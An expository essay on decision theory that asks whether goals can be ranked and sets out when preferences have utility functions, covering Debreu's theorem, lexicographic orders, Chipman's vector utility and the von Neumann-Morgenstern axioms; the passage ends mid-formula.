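# Whether goals can be ranked on a single scale, and what a utility function represents

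## Two questions about ordering: outcomes within a goal, and goals themselves

In decision theory, the study of how people and other agents choose, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, the ways things could turn out. One outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe what someone wants. Value theory, the branch of philosophy that deals with what is good, includes the question of whether some things are better to want than others. Both fields involve ranking, so a reader can easily apply a result about one kind of ranking to the other, where it may not hold.

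Suppose Mira is choosing between holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, and prefers them in that order, while Tom prefers them in reverse. (The cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015); Mira and Tom are invented.) We can ask whether Mira's preferences form an order and whether numbers can represent it. We can ask the same about Tom and get an equally definite answer. Whose order of preference is better is a different question, because it compares two orderings of cities.

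### Ordering three outcomes

An agent's preference relation is the set of pairs of outcomes for which the agent holds the first to be at least as good as the second, written X ≽ Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. Mira's relation contains Cardiff ≽ Bangkok, Bangkok ≽ Amsterdam and Cardiff ≽ Amsterdam, but none of the reverses. Tom's contains the three reverses instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes an agent's preference from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another, so "Mira prefers Cardiff" does not settle whether Cardiff is the better city.

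A relation is complete if, for every pair, it ranks at least one item as at least as good as the other. It is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together always imply X ≽ Z. A ranking is a relation with both properties. Rankings may contain ties, and a ranking without ties is a linear order. A partial ranking is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared.

| Mira's preferences | Complete? | Transitive? | Kind of relation | Utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
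|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, Cardiff over Amsterdam | yes | yes | linear order | 3, 2, 1 |
| Cardiff over the other two, which tie | yes | yes | ranking with a tie | 2, 1, 1 |
| Cardiff over the other two, with no verdict between those | no | yes | partial ranking | none |
| Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, Amsterdam over Cardiff | yes | no | cycle | none |

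A gap, where Mira has no verdict on Bangkok and Amsterdam, is easy to confuse with a tie, where she has compared them and found them equally good. Gaps are common and often harmless, since a traveller who knows that she wants Cardiff most doesn't need to rank the rest. Some gaps would close after a little thought, but others might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

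A cycle looks stranger, but it can arise simply from comparing each pair of options on a different criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, a second pair on safety and the remaining pair on looks. Mira could do the same with food, weather and museums, and end up with no favourite. Whether that would be a mistake is disputed, as discussed later.

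How often gaps in preferences occur also depends on how preference is defined. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness then follows almost automatically, provided that the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having such a judgement.

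### What the numbers stand for

A utility function u represents a preference relation if u(X) ≥ u(Y) holds exactly when X ≽ Y holds. The numbers (3, 2, 1) for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam represent Mira's linear order, and so do (100, 2, 1) and (0, −5, −6), because all three lists put Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the gap of 98 between Cardiff and Bangkok in the second list doesn't mean that Mira strongly prefers Cardiff.

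Numbers that show only order are ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an analogy from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would give the same information. Cardinal numbers also show the relative size of differences, and the usual way to get them is to ask about lotteries, which are gambles that yield stated outcomes with stated probabilities. For a finite list of outcomes, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive, which is why the last two rows of the table have no utilities. Infinite lists need further conditions.

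The word "utility" can be confusing because it once meant something else. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness, so for them an outcome was preferable because it had more utility. The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and proposed that social scientists use only the order of preferences. Most decision theorists now explain utility by preference, so Cardiff has the higher number because Mira prefers it. John Broome instead interprets utilities as measuring which outcomes are objectively better, which the mathematics also allows. The same three numbers can therefore represent one traveller's tastes or a claim about what is good, depending on which relation one starts from.

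The numbers also give no common scale for Mira and Tom. Suppose Tom's utilities are 3 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. His 3 and Mira's 3 match only because of how we assigned the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that even two people with identical rankings may differ, because the top holiday may be a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. Comparing people's utilities therefore takes a further assumption. Even with that assumption, we would be comparing how well off Mira and Tom are with their holidays, which is different from comparing their goals, since a person may be delighted to achieve a bad goal.

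### Goals as rankings

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If Mira saves money for the trip, saving is an instrumental goal. Tom may save just as hard for the opposite holiday, so the same instrumental goal can serve opposed final goals. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes final goals as those that all the agent's other efforts serve.

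Decision theory makes a similar division between outcomes, which are the objects of non-instrumental preference, and acts, which are the objects of instrumental preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She most prefers to be dry and unburdened, then dry but carrying an umbrella, and least prefers to be wet. Her preference for the act of taking the umbrella may vanish when the forecast improves, but her ranking of the three outcomes, which the theory treats as her goal, stays the same.

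In ordinary speech, a goal is usually a single target. One reason to use a ranking instead is that a target alone gives no guidance once it is out of reach. If the Cardiff trip sells out, the goal "go to Cardiff" doesn't help Mira choose between the other two cities, whereas her ranking puts Bangkok next. A ranking is needed even more under uncertainty, because an agent that cannot be sure of hitting the target has to compare the various ways of missing it.

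Another reason is historical. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* starts with Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble by the money one could expect from it. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, but he kept a single formula for everyone. The theory came to take each agent's own utility function as its starting point only with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. So decision theory began by assuming one goal for everyone and gradually dropped that assumption. Its modern form is often called Humean, after David Hume, who held that reason can fault a person's choice of means but not their ends.

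Buchak distinguishes between whether a set of preferences is consistent and whether it is reasonable. Consistency is a matter of form, so one can check it without knowing what the preferences are about, much as a logician can check beliefs for contradiction without knowing which are true. Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with an imaginary man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences can still be complete and transitive, so a utility function may represent them, but Parfit thought them irrational. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes no position on whether they are irrational and says only that such a man could be very good at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends.

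As examples of final goals, Bostrom describes an artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely, and one that maximizes the number of paperclips. The paperclip goal fits the model easily because outcomes with more clips rank higher, and the number of clips, or its square, can serve as the utility function. Counting sand fits less well because people ordinarily expect to finish a count. A ranking can put outcomes in which the count is complete above those in which it is not, but completion is then just a higher position in the ranking. An agent that also prefers a greater chance of reaching that position will usually have reason to check its count again.

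Rules pose a different problem, because someone who will not lie objects to the act of lying and may refuse even where a lie would bring about the outcome she likes best. In standard decision theory, as Buchak describes it, the value of an act depends only on its consequences. The standard repair is to describe outcomes so fully that they include everything the agent cares about. "Arriving in Cardiff after lying to the booking clerk" then becomes a separate outcome, which she ranks low. This works, but a theorist who may redescribe outcomes without limit can fit a ranking to almost any behaviour, so the claim that the agent has such a ranking is no longer informative.

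The model also gives each agent only one ranking, and Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) is the classic criticism of this. Sen observes that economists expect one ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarize what he thinks he should do and describe what he actually does (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He writes that a man with no use for those distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen would give each person several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, another that includes sympathy for others, and another for commitments that may conflict with both.

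### Ordering the goals

If a goal is a ranking of outcomes, we can count the possible goals. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) lists three for two outcomes: the first above the second, the second above the first, or a tie. Three cities allow thirteen rankings, of which six are linear orders, meaning they have no ties. In general, n outcomes have n! linear orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten outcomes. Asking whether goals form a ranking means asking about the relation between these items, each of which is a complete ordering of outcomes. The same definitions apply to the relation "at least as good a goal as", which may be complete or have gaps, and may be transitive or contain cycles. Mira's preferences among cities are complete and transitive, and so are Tom's, but this does not determine whether their two goals can be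 ranked against each other.

People compare preferences as well as outcomes. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, opens with a wife who is upset about the unwashed dishes. Asked why she didn't just ask her husband to wash them, she replies that he should want to. Her complaint is about his ranking, so clean dishes would not satisfy her. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference, and Sen proposed "metarankings", which rank a person's possible rankings. Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *A logic of higher-order preferences*, later built a formal logic for preferring some agents to others because of what those agents prefer. In these cases, the standard for comparing goals is a person's own view of which preferences are better to have. A moral theory or simplicity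 could also serve as a standard.

Philosophers disagree about whether goals have an order apart from any such choice. Much of the relevant literature is about valuable things in general, such as careers and artists, and applies to goals only if one goal can be better than another in a similar way. Some philosophers hold that there is one complete ranking, even if nobody can work out what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists Donald Regan, Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl as defenders of complete comparability. Others accept a ranking with gaps. Joseph Raz holds that some things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang argues that many such pairs are still comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

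The remaining view is that goals have no ranking until someone names a standard. Chang and Judith Jarvis Thomson hold more generally that "better" makes no sense without a respect in which one thing is better. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to expected utility, makes a similar point about tastes, that neither person is right or wrong when one likes onions on a pizza and the other likes pineapple. This view is consistent with Chang's position on parity, since two goals may be on a par even after someone has named the standard.

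## When a ranking of outcomes can be written as numbers

We can write down utilities for Mira's three holidays by hand, but it is less obvious that a utility function exists when there are infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible amount of money or time of arrival. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, mathematicians and economists worked out when one exists. Every ranking has a utility function if its outcomes are finite in number or can be put in an endless list. If there are too many outcomes to list this way, only some rankings have one, and the exceptions include some linear orders.

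### Why the relation must be complete and transitive

The real numbers are complete and transitive, and any preference relation that they represent must be so too. Suppose u represents Mira's preferences. For any outcomes x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), so she holds one of them to be at least as good as the other. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), so u(x) ≥ u(z) and therefore x ≽ z. A cycle from Cardiff through Bangkok and Amsterdam back to Cardiff would need a number greater than itself. (Several utility functions used together can represent a partial ranking, as discussed later.)

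Transitivity applies to indifference as well as preference, so it requires more than the absence of cycles. A tea drinker might like sugar but be unable to taste a difference of 100 grains or fewer. She is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and one with a single grain, between one grain and two, and so on up to 500, yet she prefers 500 grains to none. A utility function would have to assign the same number to each cup and the next, and therefore to the first and the last, so it could not represent her preference for the last.

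Economists call a relation like the tea drinker's a semiorder. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders to economics in 1956, although the mathematician Norbert Wiener had the idea earlier. In *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, Estevan (2020) sets out the usual numerical treatment, in which the agent prefers y to x only if u(y) exceeds u(x) by more than 1. For the tea drinker, u could be the number of grains divided by 100. Numbers can therefore describe some preferences that do not form a ranking, but only if a higher number does not always mean that the agent prefers that option.

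### Counting the worse outcomes

For a finite list of outcomes, let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. Mira prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so Cardiff gets 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. If she were indifferent between Bangkok and Amsterdam, each would get 2.

To see that this always works, suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is no smaller than y's. If the agent is indifferent between them, the same argument with x and y swapped shows that the counts are equal. If the agent strictly prefers x, x's count includes x itself and y's does not, so x's count is larger. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases.

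Counting the outcomes worse than each one does not work when the outcomes are, say, all whole numbers of pounds, with debts as negative numbers. Every amount has infinitely many amounts below it, so every count is infinite. In *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, Voorneveld and Weibull (2016) still use the set of worse outcomes, but measure its size in a different way. Better outcomes have larger sets of outcomes below them, so any suitable measure of the set's size will serve as a utility function.

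One such measure is available whenever the outcomes are countable, which means that we can list them so that each one appears at some finite place. The order of the list need not depend on preference. We can list the whole numbers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. We can also list all the fractions, for instance by starting with zero, then taking the positive fractions whose numerator and denominator add up to 2, then those that add up to 3, and so on, with each fraction followed by its negative.

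The first outcome on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and the nth 1/2ⁿ. The weights add up to 1, so any selection of them has a finite sum. The utility u(x) is the sum of the weights of all outcomes worse than x.

Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y. Everything worse than y is also worse than x, so the sum for x includes every weight in the sum for y. It also includes the weight of y, which the sum for y does not include because y is not worse than itself. That weight is greater than zero, so u(x) > u(y). If the agent is indifferent between x and y, the same outcomes are worse than each, so the two sums are equal.

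In the example of pounds, with more money always better, the weights of the negative amounts are 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and so on. These add up to 1/6, so u(0) = 1/6. Adding the weight of £0, which is 1/2, gives u(1) = 2/3, and then adding the weight of £1, which is 1/4, gives u(2) = 11/12. Every amount gets a number between 0 and 1.

In the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean instead assigns numbers to the outcomes one at a time. If a new outcome ties with an earlier one, it gets the same number. Otherwise, its number goes above all the earlier numbers, below them all, or between those of its two nearest neighbours, depending on where the outcome ranks. There is always room, because there is another number between any two different numbers.

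### Outcomes that no list can hold

Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list can contain them all. If the numbers on a list are written as decimals, one missing number has 6 as its nth digit when the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. This number differs from the first number on the list in the first digit, from the second number in the second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list.

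We cannot give every member of an uncountable set its own place in the sum of weights, but some uncountable rankings still have utility functions. If someone always prefers more wine to less, the amount of wine can serve as the utility function. This case is easy because we can list the fractions, and there is a fraction between any two different amounts of wine.

A set D of outcomes is order-dense if, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, some member d of D satisfies x ≽ d and d ≽ y. This d can be x or y itself, or tie with either. If d had to lie strictly between x and y, the set of whole-pound amounts would not be order-dense, because no whole-pound amount lies strictly between £4 and £5.

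In general, a ranking has a utility function exactly when it has a countable order-dense set. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this theorem to Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and Gerard Debreu in 1954. Voorneveld and Weibull use an equivalent condition, due to Jean-Yves Jaffray. It requires a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever one outcome is strictly better than another, two members of the set rank between them or tie with them, and one of those two is strictly better than the other.

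Suppose first that a countable order-dense set D exists. We can then list its members and give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any outcome x, inside or outside D, we define u(x) as the total weight of the members that are worse than x plus the total weight of the members that x is at least as good as.

If the agent is indifferent between x and y, each sum is the same for x and y. If the agent strictly prefers x, neither sum is smaller for x than for y, so we only need to show that one is larger. Take a member d with x ≽ d ≽ y. It cannot tie with both x and y, since they would then tie with each other. If x is strictly better than d, the first sum includes d's weight for x but not for y, because d is not worse than y. If d is strictly better than y, the second sum includes d's weight for x but not for y. Either way, u(x) > u(y).

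Now suppose that a utility function u exists. We need to find a countable order-dense set.

1. For every pair of fractions p < q, check whether some outcome has a utility between p and q, and if so put one such outcome into D. There are only countably many pairs of fractions, so this adds only countably many outcomes.
2. Look for jumps, meaning two utility levels with no outcome's utility between them, and put one outcome at the upper level of each jump into D. The jumps are intervals that do not overlap, and each contains a fraction that the others do not, so there are only countably many of them.

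If the agent strictly prefers x to y, and some outcome z has a utility between theirs, then there are fractions p and q with u(y) < p < u(z) < q < u(x). The outcome chosen for p and q ranks between x and y. If no outcome has a utility between theirs, then u(y) and u(x) form a jump, and D contains an outcome that ties with x. So D is order-dense.

### A linear order without a utility function

Suppose Tom now rates each holiday for safety and for comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every holiday is a point (a, b) in a square. He prefers the safer holiday, however small the difference, and considers comfort only if two holidays are equally safe. This order is lexicographic, meaning that it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. It is complete and transitive, and two different points never tie, so it is a linear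 order.

Suppose Tom's ranking did have a utility function u. For each level of safety a, Tom prefers the most comfortable holiday at that level to the least comfortable, so u(a, 1) > u(a, 0). Each level therefore has an interval of numbers from u(a, 0) to u(a, 1). If level b is safer than level a, Tom prefers even the least comfortable holiday at b to the most comfortable at a, so u(b, 0) > u(a, 1), and the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a.

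Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals do not overlap, different levels of safety have different fractions. All the fractions can be put in a list, so the levels of safety could be listed too, each in the place of its own fraction. That would give a list of all the numbers between 0 and 1, which Cantor proved impossible. So Tom's order has no utility function.

A square has as many points as a line, so the argument doesn't depend on a difference in their number. Cantor found a way to give every point in the square its own number. Writing a and b as decimals and alternating their digits turns (0.27, 0.91) into 0.2971. If Tom preferred whichever holiday had the higher number by this method, his preferences would be a linear order with a utility function. He would be comparing the first digit of safety, then the first digit of comfort, then the second digit of safety, and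 so on. Mandler describes a family of such preferences, which rank every pair of points strictly and still have utility functions. Tom's original order has no utility function because it would need uncountably many separate intervals, one above another, and the number line can't contain that many.

Some lexicographic preferences do have a utility function. A medal table that ranks countries by gold medals and breaks ties by silver has one, since we can list all the possible pairs. One such function is g + s/(s + 1), where g is the number of golds and s the number of silvers. The second term never reaches 1, so no number of silvers makes up for a gold. Tom's preferences would also have a utility function if he rounded safety to two decimal places, because there would be only 101 levels, and we could give each its own stretch of the number line. The example therefore works only if Tom can tell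 apart any two levels of safety, however close they are. It refutes the claim that every complete and transitive preference has a utility function, but it tells us little about how people choose holidays, because no actual traveller can make such fine distinctions.

*Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) quotes the finance textbook by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller as asserting that comparability and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function, and calls this "totally false". Varma adds that a utility function may not exist even when the outcomes are amounts of a single good. Suppose someone ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, and prefers the positive number when two are equally far away. Each distance must then have its own interval, from the negative number's utility to the positive number's, and the proof for Tom applies unchanged.

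So neither being a linear order nor having a utility function implies the other. Tom's preferences are a linear order but have no utility function. If Mira is indifferent between Bangkok and Amsterdam, her preferences have a utility function but aren't a linear order.

The same results apply when the items in the ranking are goals. If someone ranked the thirteen possible goals for three cities from worst to best, we could number them by counting. With an endless list of outcomes, there are uncountably many goals. (We get a different goal from each series of decisions about whether to swap the first and second outcomes, the third and fourth, and so on, and Cantor's argument shows that nobody can list all such series.) A ranking of those goals might be complete and transitive and still not fit on a number line. The theorem doesn't establish whether there is a ranking of goals in the first place,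 since it assumes a ranking and covers only whether numbers can represent it.

### What continuity rules out

An order-dense set is hard to recognize in practice, so economists usually assume that preferences are continuous, which is easier to picture. This means that if Mira strictly prefers x to y, she also prefers any outcome close enough to x over y, and prefers x to any outcome close enough to y.

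Tom's preferences break this rule. He prefers a holiday with safety 0.51 and comfort 0 to one with safety 0.5 and comfort 1, and he still would if the 0.51 were 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. But these holidays come ever closer to one with safety 0.5 and comfort 0, which he likes less than the one with safety 0.5 and comfort 1. Continuity rules out giving one thing absolute priority over another when the first can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Someone can give safety that kind of priority without being inconsistent, so continuity is better understood as an assumption about what the person cares about than as a requirement of logic.

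The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg proved the first major theorem of this kind in 1941. As Inoue (2008), in *A utility representation theorem with weaker continuity condition*, states it, every continuous ranking on a separable, connected space has a continuous utility function. A space is separable if it has a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every point, as the points with fractional coordinates do in the plane. It is connected if it is all in one piece, so that it doesn't split into two non-empty open regions. (A region is open if every point in it has some surrounding space that is also in the region.)

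These conditions imply that an order-dense set exists. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y. By continuity, the region of outcomes better than y and the region of outcomes worse than x are both open. Together they cover the whole space, because any outcome that is not better than y must be worse than x. Since the space is connected, the two regions overlap. The overlap is also open, so it contains one of the countably many points that come close to every outcome, and that point lies between x and y.

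Debreu's 1954 theorem covers spaces that can be disconnected. Under the theorem, a complete, transitive and continuous preference relation has a continuous utility function if the space has a countable collection of open sets whose unions give every open set. In the plane, the open discs with rational radii and centres with rational coordinates form such a collection.

The hard part of the proof is making the utility function continuous. The sum of weights gives the right order but has many jumps. With amounts of wine, for example, the weight of half a litre counts towards every glass larger than half a litre but not towards half a litre itself, so the utility jumps there and at every other fraction. Debreu dealt with this by using a result now called the open gap lemma. Estevan defines a gap in a set of numbers as a stretch that contains none of them, has some of them on either side, and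 is as long as possible. The lemma says that we can relabel the numbers in any set, without changing their order, so that every gap is open, meaning that it includes neither of its ends.

Suppose that the utilities in use are all the numbers from 0 to 1, including 1, and all those above 2 up to 3. The gap between them includes 2 but not 1, so it is not open. Outcomes above the gap can come as close as we like to the outcome with utility 1, yet their utilities are always more than 1 higher. Subtracting 1 from every utility above 2 removes this jump. If 2 were also in use, the gap would be open. No relabelling could close it, but it would do no harm, because it would reflect a real break between two neighbouring outcomes. Repairing gaps of the first kind is difficult because there may be infinitely many, and we have to repair them all at once.

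According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), Debreu stated his gap lemma in 1954 but did not fully prove it until 1964. The correction affected the continuity of the utility function but not the theorem about order-dense sets, which does not rely on the lemma. Easier proofs now exist. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) gives one for students with little mathematics, using the textbook construction for countable sets.

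Preferences don't have to be continuous for a utility function to represent them. If Mira cares only about catching a ferry that leaves at noon, we can assign 1 to every arrival time up to noon and 0 to every later one. These numbers represent her preferences even though her preferences are discontinuous at noon.

Half of the condition is enough for many purposes. Economists often want continuity because it guarantees that a best option exists, and Voorneveld and Weibull point out that this guarantee requires only that the outcomes worse than any given outcome form an open region. Mira's preferences about the ferry meet this requirement, since an arrival after noon is still after noon if we move it by a small enough amount. Voorneveld and Weibull's utility function, which measures the set of worse outcomes, automatically has the corresponding property.

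Inoue weakens the assumption in another way. If the outcomes form a region of ordinary space with no holes or dents, a utility function exists as long as preferences are continuous along every straight line. Inoue's example is the function 2x²y/(x⁴ + y²), set to 0 where x and y are both 0. The function changes smoothly along any straight line through that point, but along the curve y = x² it equals 1 everywhere except at the point itself, where it drops to 0. An agent who ranks outcomes by this function has discontinuous preferences that a utility function still represents.

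Continuity alone does not guarantee a utility function either. Arias de Reyna, Estévez Toranzo and Hervés Beloso (1993), in *On non representable preferences*, proved that every non-separable space with a measure of distance has some continuous preference that no utility function represents. Tom's preferences are a simple example. If we set the distance between any two different holidays at 1, no two holidays are close together, so every preference, including Tom's, counts as continuous. The space is not separable, because a set that comes close to every holiday would have to contain every holiday. Which preferences count as continuous therefore depends on which outcomes we treat as close together.

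### How far the numbers are arbitrary

If u represents Mira's preferences, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, meaning one that gives larger outputs for larger inputs.

Any two utility functions that represent her preferences are related by a strictly increasing function. Suppose u and v both represent her preferences. If two outcomes have the same u, she is indifferent between them, so they also have the same v. Each value of u therefore corresponds to a single value of v, and we can write v = f(u). If one outcome has a higher u than another, she prefers it, so it also has a higher v, which means f is strictly increasing. So v relabels the values of u but keeps their order, which is the exact sense in which such numbers are ordinal. Because f can have jumps, a continuous preference can have a discontinuous utility function, as Inoue notes.

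In the construction for countable sets, the gaps between the numbers depend on the order in which we list the outcomes, even though Mira's preferences stay the same. If we list her cities as Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, their sums of weights are 3/8, 1/8 and 0, so the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is twice the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. If we reverse the list, Cardiff gets 3/4, Bangkok 1/2 and Amsterdam 0, so the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is half the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok.

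Some familiar claims about utility therefore have no meaning if all we know is the ranking, such as the claim that each extra pound adds less utility than the last. If someone prefers more money to less, we can represent this ranking by the number of pounds, its square root or its square. Each extra pound adds the same utility on the first measure, less than the one before on the second, and more on the third. To choose between them, we would need more information, such as how the person ranks lotteries.

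A theory in which the agent always picks the best option needs only the order of the options, because any numbers that preserve the order give the same best option. Other theories of choice need more than the order. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) describes a model of an agent with limited capacity to process information, in which the probability of choosing x is proportional to e^(βU(x)), where U is utility and β is a constant. If β is 1 and Mira's utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam are 3, 2 and 1, she chooses Cardiff about 67% of the time, Bangkok 24% and Amsterdam 9%. If her utilities are 100, 2 and 1, she almost always chooses Cardiff. Both sets of numbers give the same ranking, so the utilities in this model must represent more than the ranking.

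### Chipman's proposal: utility as a series of numbers

Debreu's discovery that lexicographic preferences have no utility function prompted the economist John Chipman to ask why utility should be a single number. In *The Foundations of Utility* (1960), he proposed that utility is a vector, a series of numbers that we compare in dictionary order. Tom's utility for a holiday is then the pair (safety, comfort). A single number is the special case in which the series has one entry. Chipman showed that this case follows from an additional assumption about preferences, which he called the Axiom of Substitution.

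Chipman proved that every complete and transitive preference has a utility of this kind, with no condition about order-dense sets. Mandler gives a short version of the argument that uses only ones and zeros. For each outcome z, x gets a 1 if it is at least as good as z and a 0 if it is not. The utility of x is the series of these digits, with the outcomes z taken in the same fixed order for every x.

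Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y. By transitivity, whenever the answer for y is yes, the answer for x is also yes. The answers differ on at least the question that compares each outcome with x. At the first question where they differ, x therefore has a 1 and y has a 0, so x ranks higher.

For this to work, there must always be a first question where the answers differ. There always is one if we can list the questions. If there are uncountably many, the well-ordering theorem guarantees that a suitable order exists but does not give a way to construct it. This order may also be far longer than any ordinary list. Varma notes that some preferences have no vector utility, even if the vector can have countably infinitely many entries.

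Chipman's case for the proposal was partly economic. *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) reports his objection that insisting on single numbers means assuming a countable order-dense set, and that countability has no intuitive economic appeal. He also thought that a vector was easier to understand than a single number, and preferable even where a single number would do. His objection to countability seems right. Nothing in Mira's deliberation corresponds to a countable set of benchmark holidays, and lacking one would not be a reason to call her preferences confused. But since every ranking has a vector utility, we can infer from an agent's having one only that its preferences are complete and transitive.

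Mandler suggests asking how many yes-or-no questions a ranking requires. If the questions are well chosen, the number can be much smaller than the number of outcomes. For instance, three questions are enough to rank eight outcomes without ties. The first separates the top four from the bottom four, the second separates the top two from the bottom two within each half, and the third orders each remaining pair. Comparing every pair of outcomes directly would take 28 judgements.

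Economists have traditionally regarded a preference as simple to describe if it has a utility function. Mandler argues that a better test is how few questions are needed to describe it. Tom's preferences have no utility function, but they count as concise by Mandler's test because we can describe them by asking for the binary digits of safety and then, if those all match, the binary digits of comfort.

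## What gambles add to the numbers

Mira ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can't tell from this ranking whether she thinks Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that gambles could settle this. We offer Mira a ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and otherwise Amsterdam, and look for the probability at which she likes the ticket exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that probability is high, Bangkok is close to Cardiff on her scale.

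The method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Ordinal utilities give only the order of the prizes, so averaging them can't establish which lottery is better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, one fair coin toss has prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. If we replace the 5 with a 10, the four prizes keep their order, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better.

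Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the expected-utility rule. They used the rule in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and derived it from axioms in an appendix to the 1947 edition. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that the appendix does not contain the now prominent independence axiom, which economists formulated gradually over the following years.

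### The four axioms

The agent's preferences must now cover lotteries as well as outcomes. We can write pX + (1 − p)Y for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries. A certain outcome is a lottery that yields that outcome with probability 1. The theory treats a lottery over lotteries as identical to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities, so having to win two fair coin tosses to get Cardiff is the same as having a 25% chance of Cardiff. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries. Most versions of the theory build it into the mathematics without listing it as an axiom.

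Completeness requires that for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Mira must be able to rank, for example, a 31% chance of Cardiff against a 50% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam as the other prize in both. This is far more demanding than ranking three cities, because there are infinitely many lotteries over them. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found the axiom "very dubious".

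Transitivity has the same definition as before. If Mira finds an 80% chance of Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, and finds Bangkok at least as good as a 50% chance of Cardiff, she must find the 80% chance at least as good as the 50% chance.

Continuity requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there must be a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z. Mira, for example, must be indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gives her Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise.

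Independence requires that for any lotteries L, M and N, and any p above 0, L ≽ M holds exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Suppose a travel agent will toss a coin and send Mira to Amsterdam on tails, but to the city of her choice on heads. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, so she should also prefer the toss with Cardiff on heads to the one with Bangkok on heads, because both give her the same trip on tails. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk* describe the axiom as one of "dynamic consistency", since an agent who obeys it would not want to change her choice after seeing the coin land.

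The theorem is that preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

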